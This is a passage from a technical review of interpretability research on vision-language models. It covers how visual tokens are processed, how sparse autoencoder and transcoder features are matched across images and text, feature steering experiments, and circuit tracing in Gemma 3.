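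Some processing of visual tokens inside the language model remains useful. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs set to zero at the visual positions, which text could still attend to. Scores on general questions hardly changed, but the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2 with one change and to 50.6 with the other. The larger drop is attributed to attention in the paper's main table but to the MLPs in its appendix, so it isn't clear which kind of processing matters more.

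### Replacing late states with early ones

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) propose that language models first process the text and take information from the image only near the end. They asked two PaliGemma models from Google and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL how many objects each image contained, using 100 to 200 images for most tests.

Their main method was activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state and measures the effect on its output. In the 18-layer PaliGemma, they copied the states at layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, either for the visual tokens or for the text tokens. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how much this changed the next-word prediction. The divergence was 0.20 for visual tokens and 34.2 for text tokens. The other two models showed the same contrast.

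Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that visual tokens arrive almost fully processed. But by layer 15 the model may already have copied what it needs from the image to the text positions, in which case replacing the visual tokens would have little effect, however much they had changed. The text patch also overwrites the last position, from which the model makes its prediction, so it is bound to have a large effect. When Shanbhag and colleagues copied the early visual states into the middle layers instead, the divergence was larger, at 0.89. This suggests that the model uses the image earlier than the last few layers.

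The attention measurements have a similar weakness. In most layers, the average text token received several times as much attention as the average visual token. But PaliGemma has 1,024 visual tokens per image, so even with a weight of only 0.0005 each, they would together receive about half of all attention.

Shanbhag and colleagues also tested an explanation for why visual tokens receive less attention. They call a vector semantically dense if it already carries context-dependent meaning, and they suggest that word embeddings receive more attention because they lack this density and need more processing. For each image, they chose eight words from the caption and replaced the visual token most similar to each word with that word's embedding. Attention to those positions rose in early, middle and late layers.

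This shows that the content of a position affects how much attention it gets, but it doesn't isolate density. The replacement also differs in length and direction, and it repeats a caption word in the sequence, which may be enough to increase attention. Replacing visual tokens with unrelated words, or with vectors rescaled to the same length, would help separate these explanations.

Finally, Shanbhag and colleagues switched off the attention heads that attended most to the image. A language model judged 83% of PaliGemma's captions accurate with all heads on, and 81%, 78% and 66% with 5, 10 and 20 heads switched off. The corresponding figures for answers to questions were 68%, 72%, 72% and 68%. With 100 images, the standard error of each figure is about four or five points, so only the drop to 66% is clearly larger than chance would explain. The results suggest that these heads help with captions,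 but show no sign that they help with questions. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested their explanation by retraining a model with a different way of combining image and text.

### Neurons that turn image content into words

A model doesn't have to move visual tokens close to words to use them. A neuron in a standard MLP layer computes one number from the state and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream:

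$$h \;\to\; h + \sigma\big(k \cdot N(h)\big)\,w$$

Here σ is a nonlinear function, k determines what the neuron responds to, and w is the vector it adds. The vectors k and w don't have to be similar. If k matches the direction for a pictured horse and w raises the probability of the word "horse", the neuron connects the two regions however far apart they are.

*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) summarises a 2023 study in which Schwettmann and colleagues used a linear projector to connect an image encoder trained without text to a frozen language model, much as Merullo and colleagues had done with BEIT. The visual information was not yet in text form in the early layers. Deeper in the model, they found neurons that responded to particular visual concepts and produced the corresponding words, and these neurons causally affected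 the captions. The language model had been trained only on text, so the neurons existed before it received any images.

This is compatible with the LatentLens results. A visual token can resemble the model's internal state for "horse" in a phrase without raising the probability of the word "horse", because internal states contain much more than the model's next prediction. Neurons in deeper layers may still have to turn that content into a word.

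### Separate but readable

LatentLens finds readable visual tokens even though they remain far from text. At layer 16, the cosine similarities between visual tokens and their closest text states had two peaks in several models, one at about 0.15 to 0.2 and the other at about 0.35 to 0.4. Even a similarity of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 66°. Tokens in a separate region can still be readable because the best match only has to be closer than the other candidates.

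There is some evidence that the model uses what researchers can read in groups of visual tokens, but none for individual tokens. Fan and colleagues found that removing tokens without meaningful nearest words did no harm, while removing others did. Krojer and colleagues tried setting interpretable or uninterpretable tokens to zero and comparing the captions, but some models behaved strangely and the results were too preliminary to publish. Krojer expects that pushing a visual token towards different words would often change the model's caption or answer, but writes that someone still has to run the experiment.

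## Matching visual features to text features

Before researchers can reuse feature labels derived from text, they need to know whether a pictured dog and the word "dog" activate the same feature in the language model. Finding words for a visual token doesn't show which features it activates. LatentLens lists "dog" for a patch if the token's state is closer to "dog" than to other stored text, whether or not later layers treat the two alike.

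### Three tests for a match

Suppose one latent fires on pictures of dogs and has direction $d_i$, and another fires on text about dogs and has direction $d_j$. Researchers can test in three ways whether they represent the same feature:

- Similar directions: the cosine similarity of $d_i$ and $d_j$ is close to 1.
- Firing together: over many images with captions, the first latent tends to be active on an image when the second is active on its caption.
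- Same effect: adding or removing the direction changes the model's output in the same way for images as for text.

Each test can produce a false match. The "dog" and "wolf" features may have similar directions because the animals are alike, and the "dog" and "leash" features may activate together because dogs and leashes often appear in the same picture. Adding the "dog" direction to a visual token may raise the probability of the word "dog" without changing how the model interprets the picture. Passing all three tests is therefore much stronger evidence of a match than passing one.

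### How an offset upsets the first two tests

Suppose every visual token is the sum of a content vector c, of the kind text tokens have, and an offset m that all visual tokens share. A latent with encoder weights w and bias b then gives the token the score

$$w \cdot (c + m) + b = (w \cdot c + b) + w \cdot m$$

The term $w \cdot m$ is the same for every visual token but differs between latents. In this example, a latent fires if its score is above 1.

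| Latent | Score on text about a dog | Effect of the offset | Score on a picture of a dog | Fires on the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Unrelated | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

A researcher who looked only at the active latents would miss the dog and report something that isn't in the picture, even though the content vector is the same as it is for text. Subtracting the average visual token first would fix this only if the offset is constant.

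Vector length causes a related problem. If a latent has no bias and scores 0.3 on a text token, it scores 3 on a vector that points the same way and is ten times as long. Long visual token vectors can therefore activate many latents that would stay inactive on text.

The offset can also distort the directions an SAE learns. Suppose each image state is the sum of four content features of length 1 and an image offset of length 3. Text states have the same form but a different offset, and all the features and offsets are perpendicular to each other. An SAE without a constant term could reconstruct these states perfectly by spreading each offset over the four active latents. It would then need one "dog" direction for images, $d + 0.75\,m_I$, and another for text, $d + 0.75\,m_T$, where $d$ is the "dog" content feature and $m_I$ and $m_T$ are unit vectors along the two offsets. The cosine similarity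 of these two directions is $1/(1 + 0.75^2) = 0.64$. The SAE could also reconstruct the states perfectly with a single "dog" latent for both modalities and a separate latent for each offset, active on every state of that modality.

The third test is less sensitive to an offset because adding d changes a linear map's input along d by the same amount, whatever else the state contains. But that change still affects a visual token with a large norm less than it affects a text token.

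### Latents that fire for only one modality

In CLIP's shared embedding space, the first two tests give conflicting answers. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on embeddings of MS-COCO images and captions from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and another vision-language model, AIMv2. For each latent k they computed a modality score, the images' share of its average activation:

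$$\mu_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_k]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_k] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[f_k]}$$

A score of 1 means that the latent fires only on images, and a score of 0 means that it fires only on text. Most latents scored close to 0 or 1, and these accounted for almost all the activation. By this measure, the models share very few features between images and text.

Some latents fire for only one modality even though their directions are nearly neutral between images and text. Papadimitriou and colleagues projected all the embeddings onto each latent's direction and measured how well the projections distinguished images from text. Many of the most active latents' directions distinguished them well, but a substantial number did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2.

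Much as in the offset example, a small but consistent difference in scores can decide whether a latent fires, because these SAEs keep only the highest-scoring latents and set the rest to zero. If the cutoff is 1 and a "dog" latent usually scores 1.1 on captions and 0.9 on photographs, it will look like a text-only feature.

To find related latents across the two modalities, Papadimitriou and colleagues combined the first two tests in a Bridge Score:

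$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_i(\text{image})\,f_j(\text{caption})\right] \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The average is taken over matching image-caption pairs. A single latent often had high scores with several others. For example, an image latent for surfboards was linked to a group of text latents for related descriptions. It may therefore be a mistake to look for exactly one text latent per image latent. The score is better for finding candidate matches than for confirming them, because latents that fire often can score high even when their directions are only weakly similar.

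Rare features are also hard to match because SAEs don't learn them reliably. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings with different random seeds, the average similarity between their best-matched directions was 0.16. For the 512 most active of the 4,096 latents, which carried about 99% of the activation, the average was 0.92. A match for a rare feature such as "yak" therefore might not survive retraining, though a match for a common one such as "red" probably would.

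### Is the split in CLIP or in the autoencoder?

Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute much of the split to the way SAEs are usually trained. They assume that a concept shared by images and text should have the same average squared activation in both. To favour such concepts, they add a term to the SAE's loss that rewards an image and its caption for activating the same latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\beta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} f(\text{image}_i) \cdot f(\text{caption}_i)$$

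B is the number of pairs in a batch, and the weight β is about 0.0001. The first test used artificial data with known features. When shared concepts had the same directions in both modalities, an ordinary SAE recovered the features' activation patterns with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE. An ordinary SAE can therefore split a shared feature. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the extra term didn't seem to create false shared features.

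In real embeddings, the similarity between images and captions can come from latents active in both modalities or from latents active in only one. For the smaller CLIP model, the ratio of the first contribution to the second rose from 0.33 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) to 4.23 with an aligned one. In the five other models, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. The aligned SAE reconstructed CLIP's embeddings slightly less well, explaining 83.7% of their variance instead of 85.9%.

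The aligned SAE also provides a way to remove the modality gap. Dhimoïla and colleagues set the image-only and text-only latents to zero and rebuilt each embedding from the rest:

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{k\ \text{shared}} f_k(x)\,d_k$$

This brings the distributions closer together than centring does because it removes variation as well as the average. Suppose an image-only latent for badly cropped photographs has values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 on three images and 0 on every caption. Subtracting the average leaves −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so two of the images still differ from all the captions. Setting the latent to zero removes the difference for all three. Retrieval was almost unaffected in five of the models but worsened noticeably more in the smaller CLIP model, so some of that model's image-only and text-only latents probably helped match images to captions.

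Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption behind this method in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings, so that neither had to represent both, then found pairs of latents that fired together and compared their directions. In CLIP, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but a cosine similarity of only 0.58, an angle of about 55°. In all four models tested, even pairs with correlations above 0.8 typically pointed in somewhat different directions.

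If the directions really differ, using one latent for both has a cost. Let ρ be the cosine similarity of the two directions. The best single direction lies halfway between them and captures a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of each one's squared length, so it loses

$$1 - \frac{1+\rho}{2} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

For the baseball pair, that is 21%. An SAE with enough latents will therefore use two, unless another term in the loss favors sharing one.

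Lee and colleagues instead keep the separate SAEs and match their latents afterwards, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They tested each method by finding the right caption for an image from the latents alone. The right caption came first for 16.0% of images with their method, 6.1% with one ordinary SAE for both modalities, and 4.7% after adding Dhimoïla and colleagues' alignment term. Another alignment method did slightly better than theirs at ImageNet classification (26.6% against 25.1%). Both scores are far below the 63.3% that Yi and colleagues reported for the full embeddings of a CLIP model with coarse patches, so the latents lose much of the information CLIP uses.

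Part of the measured difference in direction could come from SAE training. But commonly used latents from different random seeds have a similarity of 0.92, which suggests that training noise is too small to explain a similarity of 0.58, at least for common concepts. A constant offset is also unlikely to explain the difference, because each separate SAE has its own constant term to absorb the offset. Lee and colleagues prove that any modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept. This is weaker evidence, because that concept could be "image" or "text", as in the two-coordinate example of CLIP's gap.

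Image and text features for the same concept seem to overlap strongly in CLIP, but they aren't identical. A similarity of 0.58 is substantial because two random directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space would have a similarity close to zero. Whether to treat an image feature and its matching text feature as one depends on the purpose. A single shared direction may be enough to remove the modality gap, but it loses detail needed to reconstruct embeddings or retrieve the right caption.

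### Text-trained autoencoders inside language models

Researchers can test for shared features inside a language model by applying an SAE trained only on text to the visual tokens. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that this could work. It describes SAEs with up to 34 million latents, trained on text activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some of the latents also fired on images of the concepts they represented in text. This result, which comes from the second test, shows that any offset in that layer was too small to stop those latents from firing. It doesn't show what share of the model's features behaved this way.

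Venhoff and colleagues followed this through every layer of their frozen model, in which a linear projector connects CLIP to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They used three measures. The first two are the reconstruction error at layer l and the share of latents that are active:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i\rVert^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{N\,D}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(h_i)\rVert_0$$

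Here $h_i$ is the state of visual token i, $\hat{h}_i$ is the SAE's reconstruction, D is the number of latents, and $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. For the third measure, they first excluded latents that fired on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text used to create the labels, since such latents are rarely informative. They then took the three strongest remaining latents across an image's visual tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of their text-based labels strongly matched something in the image.

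Venhoff and colleagues computed the first two measures on 5,000 examples and the third on 1,000. For comparison, they gave the model the same information as text. In the early layers, visual tokens had high reconstruction errors and activated too many latents. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that the language model gradually converts visual tokens into its own text features.

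The first two measures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because both depend on the length of a token's vector. If a visual token's vector is ten times as long as a text token's and the SAE misses the same fraction of each, the visual token's squared error is 100 times as large. A longer vector also pushes more latents above their thresholds. Some of the convergence could therefore come from the two kinds of token becoming closer in length. The label measure is more informative because it depends mainly on which latents are strongest. But it requires only one good label among three for a whole image, so it doesn't show that most visual tokens activate the right features.

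The result also doesn't hold for every language model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar late convergence in two sizes of Gemma 2 but none in LLaMA-3.1-8B. In LLaMA, the reconstruction error stayed high, too many latents fired at every layer, and few labels matched the image.

Despite this failure, the LLaMA model's visual tokens may still contain text-like content. LatentLens, which ignores vector length, found suitable words for 77% of visual tokens in a model combining DINOv2 and Llama 3, although that model had a more complex projector. Krojer and colleagues also found that visual tokens had extremely large vector lengths at the input of their Llama 3 models. Length and offset could therefore have kept the SAE from detecting shared features. Scaling the visual tokens to text length and subtracting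 their mean before applying the SAE would test this.

### Training a projector to match text features

Kravets and colleagues go further and train the projector to produce tokens that text-trained SAEs can reconstruct. Their method, VISTA, keeps the image encoder and language model frozen and adds the SAEs' reconstruction error to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(h^{(l)}) - h^{(l)}\rVert^2$$

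M is the set of layers where the extra term applies, here the first five, and $h^{(l)}$ is a visual token's state at layer l. Adding more layers improved the labels up to a point, but using five gave benchmark scores closest to the ordinary model's.

With this loss, visual tokens had about the same reconstruction error and number of active latents as text from the first layer onwards, in both LLaMA and Gemma. For DINOv2 with the smaller Gemma, the rate at which at least one of the three strongest latents had a label matching the image roughly tripled, averaged over layers, to 63% on photographs like those used for training and 58% on a set that included sketches, paintings and clip art.

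Kravets and colleagues also used the labels to test whether a feature fires in the right place. They took 380 MS-COCO images and selected strong latents whose labels named an object in the image. They then checked whether the visual token that activated each latent most strongly lay inside the object's bounding box.

| Image encoder | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
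| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

I-JEPA is an encoder that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image. CLIP's score of 0.201 is very low. Choosing tokens at random would do as well if the objects' boxes covered a fifth of the image on average. The low score fits Đukić and colleagues' finding that some of CLIP's patch vectors describe the whole image. But CLIP scored 0.642 with the larger Gemma, so the encoder can't be the only cause. The language model and the projector trained with it also affect which tokens activate a feature most strongly.

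The effect on performance varied widely. The table gives scores without and then with the SAE term.

| Model | GQA | POPE accuracy | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Gemma 2 2B | 43.0 → 41.0 | 81.6 → 79.3 | 994 → 943 |
| DINOv2, Gemma 2 2B | 43.5 → 42.1 | 76.6 → 76.3 | 942 → 881 |
| CLIP, Gemma 2 9B | 49.6 → 44.2 | 83.1 → 76.4 | 1,198 → 1,042 |
| DINOv2, Gemma 2 9B | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.8 → 83.2 | 1,171 → 1,086 |
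| CLIP, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.3 → 79.2 | 996 → 1,062 |
| DINOv2, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.0 → 51.6 | 76.6 → 84.2 | 1,015 → 1,175 |

Matching text features lowered scores slightly in some models and by several points in others, but it clearly helped LLaMA. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the extra term acts as a regulariser, steering training away from poor solutions. It may also have brought the visual tokens closer in length to text tokens, a change that improved LLaVA-1.5 in other experiments.

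### Do the steering results answer the circularity objection?

VISTA trains the projector to reduce the same reconstruction error that it reports as a sign of alignment, so a low error after training is unsurprising. The label matches are more independent because the loss doesn't use labels, but the extra term still favours tokens built from the latents that these labels describe.

Kravets and colleagues ran the third test in response. To remove an object, they subtracted the SAE direction for its name from the visual tokens inside its bounding box. To replace it, they added the direction for a different object. In one picture of a cat on a couch with a pillow, adding the "dog" direction made the model describe a dog on the couch and still mention the pillow. Subtracting the "cat" direction made it describe a person on the couch.

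They repeated this on 100 MS-COCO images and had a language model score the new descriptions. A description scored 0 if the change failed, 1 if it worked but the description included invented details, and 2 if it worked without them. A replacement counted only if the new object appeared and the old one was gone. The table gives average scores for training without and then with the SAE term.

| Model | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
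|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 |
| DINOv2, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.00 → 1.29 | 0.02 → 1.56 |
| I-JEPA, Gemma 2 2B | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.81 |
| I-JEPA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.10 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 1.08 |
| CLIP, Gemma 2 2B | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 |
| CLIP, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.18 |

The DINOv2 results answer the objection well. The training loss doesn't require the "dog" direction to make the model describe a dog, yet 87 of 100 replacements worked at least partly with the smaller Gemma, compared with 3 without the SAE term. Replacement is also stronger evidence than removal, because any change that damages the tokens could stop the model from mentioning a cat, but random damage would rarely produce the right new object.

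The SAE term didn't make steering work with CLIP, probably because of poor localisation. Changing the tokens inside a cat's bounding box has little effect if information about the cat is elsewhere. But even with the larger Gemma, where CLIP's localisation was much better, CLIP scored only 0.36 for removal and 0.62 for replacement. Readable labels for an image's strongest latents are therefore not enough to control what the model describes.

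The control without the SAE term provides less decisive evidence about ordinary projectors. Kravets and colleagues made their changes only in the first two or three layers, long before the layer where Gemma's visual tokens begin to match text features, and always used a strength of 10. If the control's visual tokens had larger norms, as ordinary visual tokens often do, the same addition would have changed their directions less. A fairer control would adjust the strength to each token's norm and also test the middle layers.

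VISTA shows that a frozen language model can work with visual tokens built from its text features. It does not show that ordinary projectors produce such tokens, because an ordinary projector can lead to similar captions with quite different tokens. The retrained projector is best seen as a way to build a more interpretable model. Finding out how an existing model represents images requires testing that model.

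### Evidence from ordinary models

Before VISTA, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on PaliGemma 2, Google's successor to PaliGemma, in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took a "red" direction from an SAE trained on Gemma 2, the text-only language model that PaliGemma 2 is built on. They then showed PaliGemma 2 a yellow-orange image and added the direction to the visual tokens at layer 20. As they increased the strength, the model's answer changed from yellow-orange to orange, and then to red at strengths above 75.

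This is direct evidence for the third test, in a model whose projector had no special training to match text features. The intermediate answer, orange, also suggests that the direction changed the perceived colour and didn't merely make the model write "red". But the demonstration was small, with only a few colours, and used large changes. It would be more convincing if adding the same direction to tokens for a picture of something unrelated to colour left the rest of the description unchanged.

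Gan and colleagues then tried to improve answers about spatial relations in CV-Bench by adding directions to tokens. The direction that worked best was the average state of spatial words, such as "left", minus the average state of other words in the same sentences. The table shows accuracy after adding it to different tokens.

| Model | No change | Visual tokens | Text tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
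| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3 8B | 73.3% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the text tokens, so it is weak evidence about features at the visual tokens. The scores are consistent with a test set of about 150 questions, in which case a gain of 2.7 points would be only four more correct answers. Because the direction represents spatial relations in general, the experiment can't show whether "left" in text matches "left" in an image.

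Multimodal training may also change the features themselves. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, studied this in PaliGemma 2, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-MORE, a LLaVA-style model based on LLaMA 3.1. They started with SAEs trained on the original language models and trained them further on the multimodal models' activations. A latent's change is the cosine similarity between its old and new directions:

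$$c_k = \cos\left(d_k^{\text{text model}},\; d_k^{\text{multimodal model}}\right)$$

Training the SAEs on visual tokens rotated the early-layer directions more than training them on text tokens did. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding of a mismatch in early layers, and extends it to vision-language models in which the language model had also adapted to images. Part of the rotation could come from the further SAE training itself, which used a narrow set of questions about images. Training the SAEs further on the original language model's activations for the same questions would show how much of the rotation this explains.

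Batra and colleagues then used the SAEs trained on text tokens to look for features involved in spatial reasoning. They selected latents that had rotated strongly, responded when the model received an image, and fired more often on spatial questions. To exclude latents that merely responded to spatial words, they replaced each question with a neutral prompt and kept the latents that still fired, about 60% of the spatial candidates.

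Finally, they projected one direction at a time out of the text tokens' states at every layer, leaving the visual tokens unchanged. In LLaVA-MORE, removing a direction associated with "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on the spatial examples that activated it most, but by only 0.1 points on general questions about images and 0.9 on relations such as "wears" and "holds". For the top features in each of the three models, accuracy on spatial examples fell by an average of 10.1 to 14.6 points. These averages cover the features with the largest effects, so a typical feature has a smaller effect.

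The language models therefore use specific directions at text positions to answer questions about images. But the selected latents were among those whose directions had changed most from the text-only models, so their old labels may no longer be accurate. The experiment also doesn't test what those directions do at the visual tokens.

A latent that fires on both images and text may still be harder to interpret on the image side. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on image and text tokens in Qwen2.5-VL. One latent for a park bench also fired on patches of grass. On a measure of how closely related a latent's strongest examples are, layer 15 scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because unrelated images may be more or less similar to each other than unrelated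 texts are.

Liao and colleagues grouped neighbouring image patches that the model's attention links, then trained the SAE to use the same latents within a group and different ones between groups. The overlap between a latent's active patches and a meaningful region of the image rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of latents with consistent image and text explanations also rose, by 4.3% at layer 5. Some apparent mismatches between image and text features are therefore due to how the SAE divides up the image, and a better SAE can reduce them.

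## Tracing circuits that begin at image tokens

When a "dog" latent fires on a picture, researchers still need to find out what activated it and how it affects the answer. For text, they study both with an attribution graph, which shows how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. In 2026, two groups applied this method to a vision-language model.

### From MLP layers to a graph

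SAE latents are hard to link across layers because the MLP layers lie between them. A latent's direction usually involves a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this with a transcoder, a wide, sparse network that imitates an MLP layer. It reads the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output:

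$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Training minimises $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2$ while keeping only a few latents active. Each latent has an encoder direction e, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the residual stream.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph for one prompt as follows:

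1. Run the model and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder, and add back the difference $\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$ as a fixed error term, so the model's output stays the same.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values. Everything between one latent's output and another's input is then linear.
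4. Compute the contribution of every source s to every later target t.
5. Remove the nodes and links that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour.

The contribution of latent s to latent t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, d_s^\top J_{s \to t}\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of s, and the matrix $J_{s \to t}$ combines all the fixed linear paths from s to t. All the contributions to t, plus its bias, sum exactly to the input to its ReLU.

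Suppose a "dog" latent has activation 2 at the word "dog". An attention head copies the latent's output to the last position with weight 0.5, and the copied direction has an inner product of 0.6 with the encoder direction of a "say an animal" latent. The "dog" latent then contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 to the second latent's input. If that input totals 1, the "dog" latent supplies 60% of it.

The contributions in a graph can sum exactly even when the graph describes the wrong mechanism, because the transcoders may reach the same output in a different way from the original layers. Ameisen and colleagues ran a small 18-layer model on its transcoders alone, without error terms, and it predicted the original model's next token on only about half of the test prompts. They therefore check a graph by changing latents and measuring whether later ones respond as predicted. Because the attention weights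 are fixed, the graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to them.

### What an image changes

Each starting node in a text graph is the embedding of a known token, whereas the starting nodes in an image graph are visual tokens, which have no labels. The image graph can show that a particular visual token activated a "planet" latent, but not which property of the picture was responsible. It begins with the adapter's output and doesn't trace the computation inside the vision encoder or adapter.

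Error nodes are also a bigger problem in circuits that begin at image tokens. They have no incoming links, so a path traced back to one stops there. If a transcoder trained on text reconstructs visual tokens badly, error nodes may supply most of a latent's input. The contributions would still add up to the total input, but most of it could not be traced any further.

Visual tokens with large norms make tracing circuits even harder. Each layer receives a normalised state, so anything added to a vector with a very large norm contributes little to the layer's input. In LLaVA-1.5, the unlabelled starting node could therefore supply nearly all the input to early latents at its own position.

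Splitting each starting node into the average visual token $m$ and the remainder $p_i - m$ would be one way to separate the modality gap from the picture's content. Because the graph is linear, the two contributions add up exactly to the node's total. The contribution from $m$ would show how much a latent fires merely because the input is an image. Neither of the two groups tried this.

### Mars, Earth and a hand with six fingers

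Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built the first such graphs for a vision-language model in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, using the 34-layer, 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The model's visual tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so the graphs include contributions from later visual tokens to earlier ones.

They trained a transcoder for each layer on 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned ImageNet photographs, and 72,000 examples of questions and answers about images. Each transcoder has about 164,000 latents and uses 48 at a time. They measured error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the MLP outputs.

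The FVU was lower in every layer with this mixture than with text alone, with the largest difference around layer 15. Yang and colleagues suggest that visual features make the representations easier to explain. But they tested each set of transcoders on its own kind of data, and the modality gap can lower the FVU without improving the reconstruction. Suppose text outputs have a variance of 1 and an error of 0.3, so the FVU is 0.3. Image outputs have the same variance and error, but their mean is 2 away from the text mean. In an equal mixture the variance rises to 2, so the FVU falls to 0.15. Testing both sets on the same visual tokens would show whether training on images helped.

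To label latents, Yang and colleagues examined the inputs that activated each one most strongly. For visual tokens, they added heat maps of the encoder's attention, though these sometimes missed the relevant region. Experts then grouped similar latents by hand. In the graphs the team studied, latents that combined visual and verbal content appeared only from about layer 20, although some simple number latents did so earlier. This broadly agrees with other evidence of alignment in the middle or later layers. However, as with SAEs, an offset could also split shared content into separate latents, so that the first shared latents appear later.

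Their main causal test used the prompt "This is the planet" with pictures of Mars and Earth. In the Mars run, they suppressed the visual Mars latents in the middle layers and activated the Earth latents from the Earth run's graph. Later latents and the final answer both switched to Earth. This shows that the selected latents can control the answer, but only in one example and in a model whose MLP layers had been replaced with transcoders. Repeating the intervention in the original model, with random latents as a control, would test whether the original works the same way.

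Another graph covers a picture of a six-fingered hand, for which the model answered "five". It contains a path from visual "hand" latents to "five", but Yang and colleagues found no latent for six. They suspect that the encoder didn't represent the extra finger strongly enough, or that the language model didn't use that information. A graph that begins after the adapter can't distinguish these explanations. A representation of six could also be hidden in an error node.

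Many near-duplicate visual latents fired together, which made the graphs harder to read. Yang and colleagues suggest using cross-layer transcoders, as Ameisen and colleagues did. In these, a latent reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. This should reduce duplicates across layers, but not necessarily within a layer. It also takes more compute and storage. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for a text model with only 1 billion parameters, which took 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors and about 4 terabytes of compressed activations.

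Training took Yang and colleagues about 60 hours on eight H100s. Each graph then took 20 minutes on one H100, but finding example inputs for its roughly 1,000 latents took another 20 GPU-hours. Images make this step compute-intensive because all 256 tokens of a simple picture may reveal no more about a latent than one word does. Yang and colleagues also could not evaluate the circuits quantitatively because they relied on experts.

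### Removing patches and predicting hallucinations

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, compared transcoders with SAEs on the same Gemma model. Both had 40,960 latents per layer and produced the MLP layer's output, the SAE from that output itself and the transcoder from the layer's input. For a given word in a caption, they scored each image patch by

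$$S = \sum_{l}\sum_{i} f_i^{(l)}\,\big(d_i^{(l)} \cdot g^{(l)}\big)$$

where $g^{(l)}$ measures how the word's score responds to changes in the output of MLP layer l. They then set the ten highest-scoring patches to zero. In the examples shown, the word's probability fell further with the transcoder's choice of patches than with the SAE's, and the transcoder's patches matched the word better.

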